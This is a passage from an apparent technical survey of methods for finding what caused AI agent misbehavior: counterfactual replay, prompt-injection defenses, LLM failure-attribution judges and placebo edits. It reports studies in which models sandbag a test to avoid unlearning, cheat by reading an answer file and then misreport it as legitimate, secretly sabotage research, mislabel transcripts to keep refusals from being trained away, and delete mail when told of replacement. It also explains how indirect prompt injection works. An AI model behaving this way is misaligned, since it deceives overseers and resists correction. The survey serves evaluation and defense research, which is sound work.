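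The method can switch each step of the game between the two environments, and it uses Shapley values to divide the lost points among the steps. To save work, it starts by splitting the game into halves, then discards any part with almost no effect and splits the rest again until it reaches single steps. This takes 11 rounds for a game of about 1,860 steps. At the longest setting tested, the method explained the whole loss with 156 simulated continuations, while a version that treated every step separately from the start failed to do so with 5,000.

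The mailbox evaluator could search her injected changes in the same way. If she split the changes into {A, B} and {C, D}, both groups would have large Shapley values, so she would keep both. Splitting them again would eliminate only D, the filler. The search would therefore find all three changes that matter, whereas a single ddmin search stops at {A, B} or {C}.

Li, Lee and colleagues prove that the method works if only a few differences matter, a group's effect is close to the sum of its members' effects, and those effects point in the same direction. Changes that cancel each other, such as an announcement and its withdrawal, violate the last condition, so the search could discard both.

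Their replays can also remove more than one change. Once an altered replay departs from the recorded game, every later step comes from the simulation, which has no blackouts. If the mailbox evaluator did the same, removing the replacement e-mail could also repair the archive tool as soon as the agent did something different. The deletion rate would then fall to 0 instead of 0.40, and she would attribute the tool's effect to the e-mail. She controls both environments, so she can avoid this by keeping all the other changes in place. The researchers tested their method on games, grid worlds and simulated robots, but not on LLM agents.

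### Testing whether an action depends on untrusted text

Some security systems run a small counterfactual test before an agent acts. They defend against *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an e-mail or a web page.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call the agent proposes. It rewrites the outside text to state the same facts less forcefully, turning "You should send the report" into "The text states that the report should be sent." It then asks the same agent for its next action again and blocks the original call if the agent doesn't propose an equivalent one.

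The second query keeps all the agent's earlier actions unchanged, so the test measures the text's direct influence on one decision. If the agent replayed the whole task freely, small, harmless differences in its plans would accumulate, and its next action might differ for reasons unrelated to the text. The test doesn't need to restore the environment, because the tool call has not happened yet.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard lowered the success rate of the most effective of four standard attacks from 33.0% to 0%. Attackers who knew the defense and had up to 200 attempts still succeeded in 6.6% of the cases tested. In an experiment by He and colleagues that used a milder form of rewriting with another model, an attack succeeded 12.2% of the time, so the result of a replay depends on how thoroughly the edit removes the suspected influence.

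AttriGuard also blocked some legitimate actions. With one Llama model, performance on harmless travel tasks fell by about 20%, which He and colleagues attribute to the model choosing different tools from one query to the next. A placebo would help here too, because if the agent often acts differently when the text is unaltered, a different action after rewriting is weak evidence that the text influenced it.

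Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, avoid asking the agent again by calculating how much each passage supports the proposed action:

Δ = log P(action | everything) − log P(action | everything except the passage)

The system divides this by the length of the action and does the same for the user's request. If an outside passage supports the action more strongly than the request does, it removes the instructions from the passage and lets the agent choose again.

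Many companies don't provide the probabilities used in the formula, so a smaller model calculates them in place of the agent. This works well for blocking attacks, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of an agent's action, because the two models may respond differently to the same text.

Kim and colleagues found that cleaning the passage was sometimes not enough, because the agent's earlier reasoning still repeated the attacker's idea. Attacks succeeded in 1.75% of cases with that reasoning left in place and in 0.29% with it removed. The mailbox evaluator faces the same problem if she restores a run to a point after the agent has read the replacement e-mail. If the agent has written a note saying it is about to be replaced, the note will remain after she deletes the e-mail, so she should remove it too or restore the run to an earlier point.

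They also warn that an attacker could spread an instruction over several passages so that none stands out. The evaluator would then have to remove combinations of passages.

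## Asking a language model to name the cause

Giving the transcript to an LLM judge can take a single request, while restoring a run and continuing it dozens of times takes special software and a lot of computing. The mailbox evaluator could ask the judge whether the agent deleted a message it had been told to keep, and what caused the deletion. A judge that answers the first question well may still be bad at the second. She can check the first answer against the mailbox, but nothing in the mailbox shows whether the agent would have kept the message if the archive tool had worked.

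Even the first job is hard when the outcome depends on something outside the transcript. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, gave a Mistral model 660 customer-service runs whose success depended on the final state of a database. The model labeled 99% of them failures, although 64 had succeeded, and its confidence in each verdict separated failures from successes no better than chance. The rest of this section is about the second job.

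### Three ways to ask

Researchers call the second job *failure attribution*. The judge reads the transcript of a failed run and names the step responsible, and if several agents worked together, the agent responsible too. The benchmark Who&When set the task in this form in 2025, with 184 failed runs in which people had marked the agent and the decisive step. Its developers tried three kinds of prompt:

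- All at once: the judge reads the whole transcript and names a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks the mistake has happened.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

For a run of 64 steps, the first method needs one request, step-by-step judging needs up to 64, and binary search needs 6. A step-by-step judge evaluates early steps without the end of the run, so it can't determine whether an early mistake affected the outcome. Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice. If each choice is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right only 53% of the time.

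None of these prompts is clearly best. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two with a prompt that asks for the agent and then for the step. On Who&When's shorter runs, a small Llama model named the right step in 22% of cases with the all-at-once prompt, 17% with the step-by-step prompt and 13% with the two-part prompt. On the longer runs, it scored 0%, 7% and 7%.

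*ReCast* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) defines the right answer in the usual way, as the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. Finding that step requires an experiment, but the labels in Who&When came from people reading transcripts. A judge's score on Who&When therefore measures its agreement with those readers.

### How accuracy has changed since 2025

The first results were poor. Naagarajan and Streif report original step accuracies of 25.5% on Who&When's automatically generated runs and 8.8% on its hand-crafted ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *AgenTracer* that the leading reasoning models of the time generally scored below 10% accuracy. Their specially trained model, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18%.

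Newer general-purpose models do much better without special training. Zheng and colleagues tested several from 2026:

| Model | Right step, shorter runs | Right step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |

The shorter runs averaged 9 steps and the longer ones 29. The scores for the longer runs are all multiples of 1/28, so the best and worst models differ by only four runs. The 95% interval for the best model's score is about 24% to 58%. The table covers too few runs to rank the models, but even strong judges missed the labeled step in most of the longer runs.

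Zheng and colleagues also tested *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on seven small open models. With Qwen 7B, a probe found the labeled step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the best prompt found it in 14%. They conclude that the models' activations contain information about the failure that is missing from their answers. The comparison favors the probes, though, because the researchers trained them on labeled failures and gave the prompted models none. Some of the gap may come from the probes learning how this benchmark labels failures.

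Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) got more certain labels in *Who&When Pro* by injecting the errors themselves. They exactly replayed the start of a successful run, made the agent err at a chosen step and let the run continue to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known error at a known step, from 26 benchmarks covering text, images and video. The design resembles what the mailbox evaluator does when she injects a change, but it depends on the injected errors being similar to natural ones.

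### Restarting the agent where a judge points

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked judges' answers by running the agent again. They define the *prefix value* of a run after step t as

V(hₜ) = P(the agent succeeds | it continues from hₜ with its remaining steps)

where hₜ is everything that has happened so far. A failed run starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at 0. The drop at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and over the whole run the drops add up to the starting success rate. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. The *point of no return* is the earliest step after which they could be 95% confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15%.

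For misbehavior, the evaluator would track the probability of deletion. In the mailbox, it starts at 0.76 with all four changes present. Suppose the agent encounters the broken tool and continues without deleting anything, which lowers the probability to 0.60. It then reads the replacement e-mail and decides to delete the message, and the probability rises to 1. A judge that names the delete command as the cause has picked a step that did not change the probability.

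Shen and colleagues had an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B attempt each of 150 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified 8 times. They took failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between 2 and 6 times, since there is little to locate when the agent never succeeds. To restore a run, they repeated its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared every result with the recording. They discarded about a quarter of the runs because the repeated commands printed different values. For each of the 47 failed runs that remained, they let the agent continue 8 times from points spread through the run. They then searched between the points where the success rate fell most, with up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. The study used 15,576 continuations.

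Four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) read the same transcripts and named the earliest mistake. Their 188 answers fell as follows:

| Judge's answer | Number |
|---|---|
| A step before the decisive drop | 67 |
| The decisive drop | 7 |
| A step after the drop, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| A step after the point of no return | 43 |
| No mistake | 26 |

Of the 162 answers that named a step, 107 (66%) named one where the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. The judges read 57 transcripts, including 10 successful runs as decoys. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer on only 21 of the 57. The two GPT-6 models agreed on 52, but each reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs.

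The decisive steps were usually unremarkable. In one run, the agent searched the code at step 6 and focused on the wrong class, after which the number of successful continuations fell from 9 of 32 to none. Of all the decisive steps, 81% only read something and 6% edited a file, whereas 31% of the steps the judges chose were edits. Shen and colleagues suggest that judges look for evidence of a mistake, which often appears only when the agent acts on a wrong idea it adopted earlier. That would make it much harder to attribute misbehavior to an injected change, because the change may have influenced the agent long before the agent did anything suspicious.

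The figure of 7 in 188 is less damning than it looks, for three reasons. The judges had to find the first mistake, which need not be the step where the chance of success dropped most. In 30 of the 47 runs, that chance fell gradually over many steps, so no single step caused the failure. And when Shen and colleagues simulated their own search, it found the exact decisive step in only 28% of attempts.

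The 66% is uncertain too. Many of the named steps had just 16 continuations on each side. With so few, a real fall from 0.45 to 0.35 would show up as no drop about a third of the time, and a step with no effect would often seem to have a small one. Large drops are easier to detect, and only 4 of the 95 distinct steps tested had a drop of 0.2 or more.

Their other experiment doesn't depend on the definition of a decisive step. They calculated how often the agent would succeed if it abandoned a failing run at a given point and started again with the steps it had left. Restarting at the point chosen from the measured values raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the point a judge chose lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the judges also interrupted runs that would have succeeded. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared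 with 26% for continuing.

A person and Claude Opus 5.5 labeled a subset of the runs under the same rules, and both hardly ever found mistakes in successful runs. But there was no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested for the person, or at 9 of the 12 tested for Claude. The main judges' results were similar for a second, weaker agent, with no drop at 63% of the steps tested. All this evidence concerns failed coding tasks, and both agents ran on Qwen models.

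### A rule that never reads the run

A judge can also score well for reasons unrelated to reading the transcript. Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench from the failures of customer-service agents in τ-bench, a simulation of an airline and a shop. They worked out what each customer's database should contain, then searched the run for the agent's earliest change that made this state unreachable. Canceling the wrong booking may be such a change. If the agent only apologizes and hands the customer to a human, another attempt could still finish the job, so the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up.

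Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) by one agent running on Llama 3.1 8B. The share was 2.3% for the shop tasks and 36.4% for the airline tasks. Across the other agents and benchmarks examined, it ranged from 0% to 87.4%, so the 11.1% doesn't describe agents in general.

Since most of the other labels mark the point where the agent gave up, a rule that always names the last step does very well:

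| Failed runs | Accuracy of always naming the last step |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, shop | 96% |
| Llama 8B, airline | 88% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 67% |
| Gemma, airline | 41% |
| Qwen, airline | 15% |

None of the tested methods, including a GPT-4o judge, matched the rule on the first three sets. But the best positional rule fell to near chance when scored only on failures with a confirmed decisive step, so the high scores came from the labeling convention.

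Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting the *positional lift*:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

The positional rules always name the first, middle or last step. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers choose the best rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half. The 2026 judges beat these rules on Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52% of the shorter runs, compared with about 16% for the best positional rule. But the original benchmark's score on the hand-crafted runs was 8.8%, lower than the 12% from always naming the last step.

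### Errors that give themselves away

Injected errors can leave traces in the text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) introduces four tests for whether a judge has compared the blamed step with the rest of the run or has picked up on such a trace.

In *input restriction*, a simple program tries to predict the label from part of the transcript. Xu and Gao trained a word-counting classifier that looks at each step of a *Who&When Pro* run separately and picks the most suspicious one. One run in the benchmark contains a false claim that a book is ready to be put away. To know that the claim is false, a reader needs an earlier step that notes the book is missing. The classifier never compares two steps, yet it found the injected error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, a household agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the whole ALFAgent transcripts and were right 56% to 59% of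 the time. The words the classifier weighted most heavily included "already", "so" and "now". It was also right on 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another system.

ALFAgent's runs contain another clue to the error's location. To inject an error, the benchmark's software adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then resumes the run. In ALFAgent, the resumed steps contain no written reasoning, so naming the last step with reasoning finds the error in 310 of 311 runs.

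*Cue following* tests whether a judge relies on such a giveaway. Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1 fell by at most 9 percentage points. Four models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost perfectly on the original runs, and a leaderboard based on those runs would have put them 41 points ahead of GPT-4.1. On the edited runs, their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points.

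The third test, *residual accuracy*, counts how often the judge is right on the runs that the simple program gets wrong. *Aggregation*, the fourth, checks whether the ranking of two methods survives a different mix of failures or a different score. On a benchmark called AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a word-counting classifier were each right on 82 of 163 failures:

| Method | Injected errors | Natural failures |
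|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The tie came entirely from the proportion of injected errors in the test set. All the coding failures were injected, so the type of task, and not only the injection, may explain part of the contrast.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for its own word-based program, which learns by comparing steps within each failed run. The program found 90.9% of the injected errors in *Who&When Pro*, but only 27.1% of the errors in 218 natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant. It still found 86.8% of the injected errors when the words that carry most of the meaning were hidden. On agent systems it had not seen in training, it was right on 49.0% of the *Who&When Pro* runs, no better than always naming the last step (49.4%).

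Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a trace of the injection from a mistake the agent states so plainly that a single step reveals it. In either case, a high score on injected errors is weak evidence that a judge will find natural ones.

### The case for using judges anyway

The simplest argument for using a language model as a judge is that it takes less compute than replay. Shen and colleagues needed 331 continuations for an average run, while a judge needs only one transcript. A judge also works where replay is impossible. For example, anyone with the log from Summer Yue's agent can ask a model to read it, even though nobody can restore the inbox the agent deleted emails from.

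Judges without special training also withstood Xu and Gao's tests better than the programs that outscored them. Moving the giveaway barely affected them, and GPT-4.1 was much better than the word-counting classifier on natural failures. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a frontier LLM judge had the highest estimated accuracy for locating failures in 126 runs from Who&When, although eight judges scored too closely to rank. In Shen and colleagues' study, the two GPT-6 judges came closer to the real losses than any other method of reading the transcript. About 16% of the agent's lost chance of success lay within one step of their answers, compared with 4% for a random step.

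Some of a language model's apparent errors arise because it and the benchmark define the cause differently. Naagarajan and Streif told a Mistral judge that when an agent gives up, the benchmark counts the point where it gave up as decisive. The judge's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another. It had been naming earlier causes, which might have been more useful to an engineer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and that much of the belief that language models are bad at this task comes from benchmarks that accept only one. Another benchmark, TRAIL, provides some support for this, since 81% of the 143 TRAIL runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined had more than one marked error.

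This defense explains low agreement with labels, but not why restarting at the judges' chosen steps failed to help in the study by Shen and colleagues, since the agent's success after a restart didn't depend on the labels.

A judge's answer can still be a useful hypothesis if a real test follows. *ReplayRCA* showed that the best model's proposed corrections made failed runs succeed far more often than a placebo did. But the benefit was small for finding the exact step. Shen and colleagues simulated a search that checked the judge's step first. It confirmed that step in only 40 of 940 attempts and reduced the average number of continuations from 276 to 255.

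The mailbox evaluator would be asking less of a judge. She has only four changes, so the judge's ranking would only decide which one she removes first. A bad ranking would waste some runs but wouldn't change her conclusion, as long as she tests the rest. She should be more careful with a long list, because she might never test the changes that the judge ranks last.

### From steps to injected changes

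Most of these studies are about which step or agent was responsible. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the evaluator's question because it is about which earlier part of a run explains a given action. That part can be a user's instruction, a stored memory or a tool result in which an attacker has hidden a command. The paper's benchmark has more than 1,300 runs in which agents did their task, did something unsafe or refused to.

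The benchmark labels each action with one primary cause. For some unsafe actions, it also labels a chain of other components that passed the attacker's command along or helped carry it out. In the mailbox, the deletion needed both the goal and the replacement e-mail, but an annotator would have to choose one as the primary cause. The benchmark also treats a tool call and its result as one component, so it can't distinguish an agent that used the archive tool badly from an archive tool that was broken.

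Chen and colleagues tested two methods on the benchmark, neither of which is an LLM judge. One measures how support for the action changes as components are added in order, and the other removes one component at a time. Language models helped write the benchmark's labels, which people then reviewed. A high score would show that an LLM judge agrees with careful readers about the source of an action. The evaluator would still need to rerun the agent to learn whether removing that source prevents the action.

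Injected runtime faults, such as a tool that returns an error, give more reliable labels because the experimenter put them there. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests judges on tool-using runs whose labels are correct by construction, using a fixed agent whose behavior is known. Any problem the judge reports in a clean run must therefore be a false alarm. This mainly tests whether a judge notices a fault, but a fault can be present without causing a failure. The coding agent in *VERSE*, for example, succeeded despite most of the single faults.

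The low step accuracies therefore don't directly predict how accurately a judge would identify injected changes. The evaluator's question is easier in one way, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time with four changes but almost never with 60 steps. She can also give the judge an exact list of what she changed.

The evaluator's task is harder in other ways. The benchmarks mostly assume one error per run, whereas her changes can interact, or each can be enough to cause the misbehavior by itself. A single transcript can't show that the replacement e-mail matters only when the agent also has a goal, because seeing that requires comparing many runs. An announcement that another system will replace the agent also looks more like a cause than a tool error does, because it suggests a motive while the error looks routine. If judges tend to pick what looks like evidence, as Shen and colleagues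 suspect, they will probably name the announcement too often. No study here tested that, so an evaluator has to test the judge she plans to use.

### Testing a judge on known causes

She can do so with runs whose cause she has already established by experiment. In the mailbox, she knows that the replacement e-mail (A) and the goal (B) work only together, the broken tool (C) works alone and the filler (D) does nothing. By leaving out one trigger, she can collect deletions with a known cause:

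| Changes present | Correct answer | A mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | The tool | Blaming the filler |
| A, C and D | The tool | Blaming the replacement e-mail |
| B, C and D | The tool | Blaming the goal |
| A, B and D | The goal and the e-mail together | Naming only one of them |
| Any of these, but the agent kept the message | No deletion to explain | Naming a cause anyway |

She can't use deletions from runs with all four changes, because she can't tell which trigger caused them. The runs with A, C and D are especially informative, since the replacement e-mail is plainly visible but had no effect. With a real agent, equal deletion rates with and without the e-mail would not quite rule out an effect in some runs, so she should prefer changes that have no effect in several different environments.

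The prompt has to state what counts as a cause. The investigator might ask the judge for the smallest group of changes that was enough to produce the deletion, and let it answer that no change was responsible or that the cause is unclear. Leaving out the definition can halve a judge's score, as happened with the Mistral judge.

She then needs a baseline for the score. If she collects ten deletions from each of the first four rows, a rule that always names the tool as the cause will be right 75% of the time. Using 30 deletions in total from the first three rows and 30 from the fourth lowers this to 50%. A harder baseline to beat is the same judge given the list of changes without the transcript. If it scores just as well, its answers are based on what the changes look like, and its explanations of particular runs are not evidence of what caused them.

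Xu and Gao's other tests are easy to adapt. The evaluator can reword the injected e-mails, change their order, and make sure they don't differ from ordinary mail in length, date format or style. The judge's answers should stay the same after these changes. If she has trained a judge on examples, she should test it on environments it has never seen, because the trained models in Xu and Gao's study seemed to do very well until the giveaway was moved.

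An investigator should also ask the model more than once, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times for 19 of 20 transcripts, while o3 did so for only 5. Yet most of the steps GPT-6 Astra named had no effect on how likely the agent was to misbehave.

Collecting 60 deletions would take about 125 runs, 75 to get 30 deletions from the broken tool and 50 to get 30 from the goal and the threat. If the judge is right on 45 of the 60, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 63% to 84%, which is better than the 50% from a fixed answer. But by then the evaluator will have already measured everything she could learn from the judge about this mailbox. The test is worth running only if she will use the judge on many other environments. In those environments, she should still check a random sample of its answers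 by removing the change it named and rerunning the agent.

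## Checking what an edit really changed

Suppose the mailbox evaluator removes the replacement e-mail, reruns the agent many times and sees the deletion rate fall from 76% to 40%. The e-mail clearly contributed to the deletions. But the result doesn't show that the agent deleted the message to avoid being replaced, because that explanation depends on one feature of the e-mail and the edit removed every feature at once.

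| What else the removal changed | Why the deletion rate might fall | An edit that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A shorter inbox makes the instruction to keep the message easier to find | Put in a neutral e-mail of the same length |
| Tone | The e-mail was the only urgent one, and urgency led to hasty tidying | Put in an equally urgent e-mail about a fire drill |
| Salience | The e-mail drew attention to old messages by mentioning a handover | Announce a handover between two human colleagues |
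| Realism | The e-mail made the mailbox look like a game | Compare how often the agent suspects a test |
| Clarity of instructions | The agent took the e-mail as a request to clear the mailbox for its successor | Keep the e-mail and add that nothing needs clearing |

If one of these explanations is right, her measurement is still correct, but the motive she inferred from it is wrong.

### Edits that do too much or too little

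Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, describe an edit that removed one influence and added another. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. It could cheat by reading a file containing the answer, and did so in 76.8% of runs. To test whether the pressure of being assessed mattered, the researchers presented the task as a casual game, and cheating fell to 56.5%. But the model's written reasoning showed that it mistook the casual version for a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick more often than it did the original. That probably encouraged cheating, so the 20-point fall may understate the effect of the assessment.

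An edit can also fail to change what the researchers wanted it to change. In another of their environments, DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would lead to unlearning instead of deployment. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. The researchers suspected that it had misunderstood which result the user wanted, so they added a sentence saying the goal was to measure its maximum ability. The rate of deliberate failure fell only to 34.9%. In its reasoning, R1 often acknowledged the new sentence but gave more weight to the stated consequences.

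Kroiz and Singh report in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* that two edits that were more thorough worked much better, lowering R1's rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, and that the same approach lowered the rate of OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to 0%. Both edits removed a phrase about deployment and lengthened the documentation. One then labeled the consequences as a note for developers that models should ignore, and the other moved them to a list of past changes. Kroiz and Singh conclude that confusion entirely explained the low scores. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the edits also made the consequences less prominent. A model that did care about deployment might have responded the same way, although the second edit stated that the policy still applied. The added sentence about maximum ability tested confusion more directly, and more than half of the behavior remained.

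### Placebo edits and alternative wordings

A *matched placebo edit* changes the environment by about as much as the real edit but leaves the suspected feature alone. A placebo continuation, by contrast, changes nothing. The mailbox evaluator could replace the threatening e-mail with one of the same length, position and tone, announcing that a new system will replace the office printer.

Suppose the deletion rate is 40% when a lunch menu replaces the original e-mail and 70% when the printer announcement does. The threat to the agent would then account for only about 6 of the 36 points. The rest would come from something the original e-mail and the printer announcement share, perhaps their urgency or the idea that old things will soon be replaced.

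She should also write each edit in several ways, because one wording may have a peculiarity she hasn't noticed. Singh and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 that a morally troubling project to displace people for new infrastructure was legal. A general assurance lowered the rate at which the model exposed the project from 62% to 33%, but an assurance citing specific laws lowered it only to 46%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Testing only one version would have led them to badly misjudge how much the law mattered to the model. Five wordings run 20 times each support a claim about threats in general better than one wording run 100 times.

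### Edits with opposite predictions

An edit is most informative when rival explanations predict different results. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used such an edit in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* to investigate why Anthropic's models gave false labels when they judged other models' transcripts. In each of 18 transcripts, a model refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to label whether the model had complied, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

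According to the prompt, developers would use non-compliant transcripts to discourage similar behavior in future models. With this prompt, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. It might have classified an ethical refusal as compliance with some higher instruction, or it might have mislabeled the refusal to protect it from being trained away.

Lynch and colleagues then reversed the consequence of the label, so that developers would discourage whatever the judge labeled compliant. If the judge had misread the rule, it should have made the same mistake about as often as before, but if it was protecting the refusal, it now had a reason to give the correct label.

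| Stated use of the labels | Wrong labels, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Discourage behavior labeled non-compliant | 85.6% |
| Discourage behavior labeled compliant | 16.7% |
| No stated use | 27.8% |

The large fall after the reversal is good evidence that the consequence influenced the label. A fall after deleting the sentence would have been weaker evidence by itself, because deletion also shortens the prompt and makes it less provocative. The reversed prompt has nearly the same length and tone as the original, so the reversal controls for both.

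Misreading also caused some of the errors. When the prompt gave no consequence, the judge was still wrong in more than a quarter of calls, and its reasoning in those cases usually reinterpreted refusal as a kind of compliance. When the researchers ruled out this reading with a stricter definition, wrong labels under the original consequence fell to 6.7%. But the error rate alone doesn't show that the judge returned no valid label in 75.6% of those calls, mostly because it refused to choose.

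They also found that a limit on output length had distorted one result. Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to mislabel 50.0% of transcripts, but it often reached the limit before giving a label. With a higher limit, the figure was 74.4%. Evaluators should therefore count missing answers separately in every condition, because an edit that makes an agent think longer could otherwise appear to improve the agent's behavior.

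### Does the agent suspect a test?

An agent that suspects a test may behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks the situation is a game. This matters for attribution because an edit can change how suspicious the agent is. Järviniemi and colleagues analyzed three Claude 4.5 models and found that goal conflicts and threats raised the odds that the models mentioned a test, by a factor of about two at most. Stating whether humans would review the model's actions had a similar-sized effect on suspicion but little effect on misbehavior.

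Suppose an agent deletes the message in 60% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test, and in none of the runs where it does. Adding the threat raises the share of runs where the agent suspects a test from 10% to 40%, and has no other effect. The deletion rate then falls from 54% to 36%, so the threat seems to protect the message.

The usual check is to have an LLM judge mark the runs in which the agent mentions a possible test, then compare those runs with the rest. Singh and colleagues found nearly identical disclosure rates in the funding e-mail whether or not the agent made such remarks. They suggest that the model noticed something artificial but didn't work out what the researchers were measuring, so it had no obvious way to adapt its behavior. They still excluded the runs with such remarks, which made up less than 10% of the total in each experiment.

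There are often too few runs to tell whether a model misbehaves more or less often when it mentions a possible test. Lynch and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a simulated research job in which it sometimes secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. The 95% intervals are about 32% to 81% and 22% to 78%, so the true rate could be much higher in either group.

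Excluding runs in which the agent suspects a test can introduce its own bias. If long deliberation makes an agent more likely both to suspect a test and to misbehave, excluding those runs removes many of the failures the evaluator wants to explain. She should report the results with and without them. An agent may also suspect a test without writing that down, and the judge will miss those cases.

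A more direct method is to deliberately change how much the model suspects it is being tested. *AI Self Preservation Is Probably Due to Instruction* describes a small experiment based on Anthropic's scenarios in which models could resort to blackmail, leak information or let someone die. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made them behave slightly better, but they still caused harm at a high rate. Suspicion therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the harm in those scenarios.

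### The funding e-mail

Singh and colleagues' investigation of the funding e-mail, in which Kimi K2.5 often told investors about a client's surveillance of an ethnic minority, shows how much work it can take to explain one behavior. The researchers first replaced the contents of the legal review that revealed the surveillance with something mundane, and disclosures stopped completely. They then tested possible motives one at a time:

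| Edit | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The client watches vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Remove a sentence saying that humans seldom review the logs | 51% |
| State that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Add an assurance that the work is lawful | 56% |
| Warn that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Move the company's operations from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Warn that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |

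The largest fall, 30 points, came from the edit that the researchers describe as removing the ethical content. After the edit, the client still ran a surveillance system, but it tracked vehicles instead of persecuting a minority. To check the edit, the researchers asked the model to justify its changes to the e-mail. Human rights disappeared from its justifications, and mentions of ethics fell from 84% to 26%, so the edit removed most of what it was meant to remove. But it also gave investors less to fear, so concern for investors could account for part of the fall.

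None of these edits ended the disclosures, and the country shows why the researchers also had to combine them. Its small effect in the original environment could have been chance. In a version without several of the other motives, its effect depended on one more line, which said that documents for investors had described the client misleadingly:

| | Line about misleading documents present | Line removed |
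|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the line had no effect while the company was in Myanmar, and moving the company had little effect while the line was there. Doing both lowered the disclosure rate by 15 points. Either cue alone seems to have been enough to produce some of the disclosures, much as either trigger alone can cause the message to be deleted in an overdetermined mailbox run.

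The researchers also changed who would receive the e-mail. The model disclosed the surveillance to the board in 88% of runs, to new investors in 65% and to a company considering a takeover in 56%. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. They concluded that the model was protecting people with money at stake, because the rates would have varied less across recipients if it had been motivated only by ethics.

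That is plausible, especially given the low figures for the reporter and the regulator. But changing the recipient also changes what belongs in the e-mail. A writer could leave the client out of a letter to a landlord because the client is irrelevant there, without caring any less about the landlord. The recipient edits also complicate the claim that ethical concern is the largest driver of the behavior. Switching from investors to landlords lowered the rate by 54 points, nearly twice as much as switching from people to vehicles.

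### What an agent's own explanation is worth

Kimi K2.5's justifications did not match the experimental results. In runs where it disclosed, at least 96% of its notes cited protecting investors, a similar share cited legal compliance, and 84% cited ethical concerns. But the edit aimed at ethics had about three times the effect of the edits aimed at investors or the law.

This is weaker evidence against self-reports than it looks, because the notes show only how often a reason came up, and a model can mention a minor reason every time. When Singh and colleagues asked the model to rank five motives, it ranked human rights first most often, which agreed with the experiments. However, they had taken the five motives from their own earlier analysis, so the model could only choose among explanations they already considered likely.

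A model's answer can also depend on whose behavior it thinks it is judging. After Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in the guessing game, the researchers asked it whether its solution was legitimate, and it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When it judged the same kind of run as an outside observer, it never said yes. In a pretend security audit, it claimed in 4 of 20 cases to have found the number by an honest search. An evaluator who asks an agent about its motives afterward may therefore get an excuse made up in response to the question.

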